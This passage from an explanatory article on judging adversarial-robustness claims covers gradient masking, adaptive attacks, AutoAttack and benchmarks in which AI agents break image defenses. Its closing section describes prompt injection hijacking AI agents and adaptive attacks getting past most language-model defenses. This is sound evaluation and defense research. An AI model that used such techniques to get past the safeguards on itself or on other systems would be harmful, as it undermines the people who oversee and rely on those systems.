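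They therefore ignored the detector and attacked only the classifier until it was highly confident in the wrong label. In the early version's detailed test, accuracy fell to 2% at ε = 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The summary table gives an accuracy of 5% at a larger ε, which should have made the attack easier. The paper doesn't explain the difference. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) separately found that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples made for another network.

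### Responses and objections

The defense designers who spoke publicly mostly accepted the main point. WIRED's *AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix* (Tom Simonite, 2018) quoted Bo Li, who co-wrote the LID paper, as saying that the attack revealed "some problems we need to take into account". Zachary Lipton, who co-wrote the SAP paper, hadn't studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defense. Yang Song declined to comment because the work was under review, and Google declined to discuss its paper. WIRED also mentioned some academic debate over details.

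Athalye and colleagues first reported circumventing seven of eight defenses, then added cascade training in the final version, which made the count seven of nine. In their ICML slides, they counted 13 ICLR defense papers in total, although the paper's phrase "seven of nine accepted defenses" sounds like it covers all of them. The paper names three that they left out, two with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They also counted Defense-GAN as circumvented, although it still classified more than half of the images correctly.

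Including LID is also debatable, because Ma and colleagues told Athalye's team that they hadn't intended their detector as a defense. Without it, the count would be six of eight. But Ma's team had argued that the detector was hard to evade and had tested it against an attack of their own, so it was fair to check that claim.

Guo's team said their defense might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how the quilting worked. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. This claim is weaker than white-box robustness, and it depends on the defender keeping those details secret.

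Another objection is that Athalye and colleagues usually broke the parts of a defense separately and often didn't test the defense together with adversarial training. They conceded both points in the slides, but replied that combining weak defenses rarely produces a strong one unless each covers another's weakness, and that adding a defense to adversarial training sometimes works worse than adversarial training alone. The thermometer result supports the second reply, but neither reply rules out that some untested combination would have done better.

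They also asked whether obfuscated gradients are "just gradient masking" and answered no, because otherwise seven of nine defenses wouldn't have relied on it. This argument isn't convincing, since researchers can repeat a known mistake, and the paper defines obfuscated gradients as a kind of gradient masking. The new term is more useful as a guide for attackers. Once they know which step of a defense spoils the gradient, they can often choose a way around it, although the first choice may fail, as it did with SAP.

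## Judging a claim that a model is robust

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but experiments alone can't rule out every attack that the threat model allows. A reader of a defense paper therefore has to judge how hard its authors tried to break their own defense, and "Obfuscated Gradients" ends with advice on how to do so.

### Pin down the claim

Athalye and colleagues want every defense paper to state a threat model. Researchers use labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" in slightly different ways, so listing what the attacker knows is safer: the network's design and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random values or only their distribution, and what the model returns when queried. Defenders may keep some of this secret, but a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the design and the training algorithm, and send queries.

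The claim also has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031" is specific enough, but "attackers need changes twice as large" is only if the paper defines the baseline. The paper must also publish every setting, and preferably the code and the trained model, so that other people can check the claim. Only four of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 came with complete code.

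Published code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed varied defenses and linked to code, but got the defenses from only 46 working. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Few people will ever check those papers as a result, though their claims may still be correct.

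How much robustness is enough depends on the use. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A corrupt printer could print bubbles that look empty but that the classifier reads as votes. Suppose that one candidate leads by 45% to 43%, the other 12% of voters leave the race blank, and every ballot carries a doctored bubble for the trailing candidate. If the classifier has a robust accuracy of 90%, it reads a tenth of these bubbles as votes, and the trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. The leader loses about 1.4 points if 30% of the supporters whose ballots now show two votes submit them anyway. The trailing candidate wins by about half a point. (Mahmood and colleagues use starting shares that don't add up to 100%, but they reach the same result.)

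### Check that the attacker had enough time

Some defenses look strong because the attack stopped early. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to, say, fewer than several thousand steps. An adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still exists, and the defender cannot stop a white-box attacker from waiting or renting more computers.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show how much the number of attack steps can matter. They tested defenses that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it, in the hope that compression discards the adversarial change. One of the compression models, CRDR, can fill in realistic detail that compression removed. With that detail filled in and a perturbation budget of 8/255, an ImageNet classifier kept 24.4% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD, 10.9% after 50 and 6.5% after 400.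 Most of the paper's comparisons use 10 steps, so they make the defense look considerably stronger than it is.

A limit on queries is more reasonable, because the owner of an online service can enforce one by charging for queries or blocking heavy users. A paper may fairly claim robustness against an attacker with 1,000 queries, but that result is little evidence of robustness against an attacker with 10,000.

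### Look for four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients. Every defense they knew of that masked its gradients showed at least one.

**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then continue, so it should never do worse. If it does, it has probably got stuck. Readers can make this comparison only if the paper reports both kinds of attack. SAP, the defense that drops neurons at random, was originally tested only against a one-step attack.

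It is a warning sign when black-box attacks beat white-box ones, because the white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, the designers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different model cut it to 67%. Both figures came from the designers' own tests, so a careful reader could have seen the problem before anyone applied BPDA.

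If an attack with unlimited perturbation doesn't reach 100% success, the attack needs to be improved. An attacker who may change every pixel value by its full range can replace the photograph with any other picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.

**Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** Random changes are a very inefficient way to look for adversarial examples because an image has so many values. If a gradient attack finds no adversarial examples but 100,000 random points within the budget include some, the gradient is probably misleading. A defense called k-Winners-Take-All shows a related pattern on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It scored 18.5% in the standard test, but 7.4% after a longer attack that relied mainly on 30 restarts of a random search.

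The ballot classifiers showed the third sign, even though they had no defense at all. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked one of them, ResNet-20, with the usual loss, it kept 100% accuracy under unlimited perturbation. The cause was rounding. For one ballot mark, the network gave the right label a score of 49.2 and the wrong one −48.6. Softmax turns that gap into a probability of about 10⁻⁴² for the wrong label, which the computer rounded to 0. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies by this gradient, so the gradient with respect to the image was also zero. When Mahmood and colleagues instead attacked the difference between the two raw scores, whose gradient doesn't vanish in this way, accuracy under unlimited perturbation fell to 0%.

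A warning sign shows that an attack is unreliable, but it doesn't show how robust the model is. With the corrected attack, the same ResNet-20 still had 99.5% accuracy at a budget of 16/255. Another copy, trained on a harder set of marks, had no robustness, and the corrected attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at both 4/255 and 16/255. Under the faulty attack, its accuracy rose from 17% at the smaller budget to 65% at the larger one. That rise should also make a reader suspicious, since the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows.

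### Telling a masked defense from a weak one

Räber and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two of their compression models. Hyperprior tries to keep the reconstructed image close to the original, while CRDR in its realistic setting also tries to make it look natural. They attacked both with 400 steps of PGD, and then attacked Hyperprior again using random noise in place of its gradient. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

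| Budget | Hyperprior, own gradient | Hyperprior, random noise | CRDR, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.2% | 79.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 36.9% |
| 4/255 | 78.9% | 79.2% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.2% | 78.7% | 6.5% |
| 16/255 | 77.8% | 76.6% | 1.3% |

Hyperprior's accuracy barely changes as the perturbation budget grows, and its gradient is no more useful to an attacker than noise. It also shows the second warning sign, because at 8/255 a black-box attack that ignored the defense left 27% accuracy, while the white-box attack left 79%. Räber and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient in the backward pass. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0.02%.

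CRDR's accuracy, by contrast, falls steadily as the budget grows, and at 8/255 attacks using its own gradient worked slightly better than attacks using the imitation network's. Räber and colleagues conclude that its robustness isn't due to masking. That is mostly convincing, but some masking is likely, because they also found that CRDR's loss was much more irregular than the undefended classifier's and that the imitation sometimes worked better at 16/255. The remaining robustness also isn't very useful, since CRDR lowered accuracy every time they added it to one of 11 leading models from RobustBench.

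### Ask whether the attack was adaptive

A defense can show none of these signs and still be weak, because every test depends on which attacks someone thought to run. Athalye and colleagues therefore also require an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. If the designers change a setting in response to a successful attack, they have a new defense that needs a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to test data, which researchers should use only after they have finished adjusting a model.

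In February 2019 Athalye, Carlini and seven co-authors expanded this advice into a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Designers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but the attacks were often too weak. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations.

The word "adaptive" in a paper isn't enough to show that a model is robust, as a defense from October 2026 illustrates. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) defend against an attacker who sends images to a model and estimates the gradient from the probabilities it returns. Their defense keeps the predicted label but alters the probabilities so that the estimated gradient points in a wrong direction. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, it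 cut one attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 4%.

For their adaptive evaluation, Javeri and colleagues added two existing techniques to a random-search attack. The first, EOT, averaged ten responses from the model. The defense isn't random, so it returns the same response to the same image every time, and averaging ten of them changes nothing. Javeri and colleagues present the fact that averaging can't remove a fixed bias as a strength of the defense, but it also means that EOT couldn't have tested the defense. The second technique, Pendulum, reverses direction when the attack stops making progress. It is a better test and succeeded on 30% of the images, compared with 24% for EOT, but it wasn't designed for this defense either.

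An attack designed for this defense could exploit the fact that the defense never changes the predicted label. An attack that uses only labels gets the same answers as it would from the undefended model, and adversarial examples built on a substitute model work as well as before. Javeri and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from their threat model because attacks that use probabilities usually need fewer queries. They can legitimately restrict their claim this way, but a company that deploys the defense will face all three kinds.

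Their measurements also suggest that the defense mostly slows attackers rather than stopping them. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction the defense exposed differed from the true direction by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small step that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step in the true direction. On ImageNet the angles were often larger, around 50 degrees, but a small enough step still makes progress at any angle below 90. The obvious next experiment is to raise the query limit.

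### Use standard tests as a minimum

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to give researchers a reliable attack they don't have to tune. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a black-box random search. This mix makes some warning signs easy to spot. For example, the gradients are suspect if Square Attack fools the model on images where the gradient attacks failed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the other attacks found nothing beyond what the two PGD versions found on its models, and calls this "consistent with the absence of gradient masking", which is about as strong a conclusion as the result can support.

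RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results and lists a lower figure when a stronger attack is known. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance was 73.71%, from a large network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first. The original adversarial training model from 2018 scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. The method has improved a great deal since then, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of images under a change that people can hardly see.

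AutoAttack, a standard test, can overstate a model's robustness. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to the leading network. AutoAttack gave it 75.28%, which would have put it first, but BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the addition. When its designers added MeanSparse to another network, AutoAttack showed a gain of one point, but BPDA showed a loss of two. AutoAttack gave a different defense 71.28%, but adding adversarial examples made for the model it was based on reduced this to 64.20%.

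Small differences between papers' scores can also come from how they ran the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, which is close to the gap between the top two entries.

### Automated attacks on defenses

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason so few defenses get a thorough one. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI systems can do this work. Each system receives a defense's description and code, and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects, plus 24 published defenses that were rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyze.

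In the final version, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of AI agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Progress on the exercises was a poor guide to progress on the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises, barely more than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5's 75%, but it broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for Sonnet 3.5. Some of the defenses already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although in an early version of the study, giving a model the relevant attack paper didn't help much.

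These figures are old by the field's standards. In March 2026 the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. Models have since become far better at programming and research. In *Claudini*, AI agents with access to more than 30 existing attacks on language models devised new ones that worked better. If current systems can do the same for image defenses, designers will have little excuse for omitting a serious adaptive attack. A failed automated attack would still be weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that a failed human attack is.

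### Why language models are harder to judge

Defenses for language models have repeated much of this history. In 2025, researchers tested twelve of them, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten defenses against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. Five stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on one agent, but an adaptive attack got past four of those five to some degree. The exception, Progent, restricts what the agent can do instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

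In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that it is harder to judge whether a chatbot is robust than whether an image classifier is. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within ε, and a program can check both. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, so there is no natural limit like ε. Deciding whether the chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, and an answer can sound dangerous but be useless. Researchers often have another language model grade the answers, but that model also makes mistakes.

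Searching for attacks is also harder because text consists of separate words or word fragments, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts along a gradient. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for images. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a published result impossible to repeat.

The warning signs that refer to "unlimited perturbation" and "random search within the budget" also have no clear meaning when there is no budget and the attacker may write any text. Prompt injection is easier to test than harmful answers because the tester can specify an action in advance and check whether the agent carried it out.
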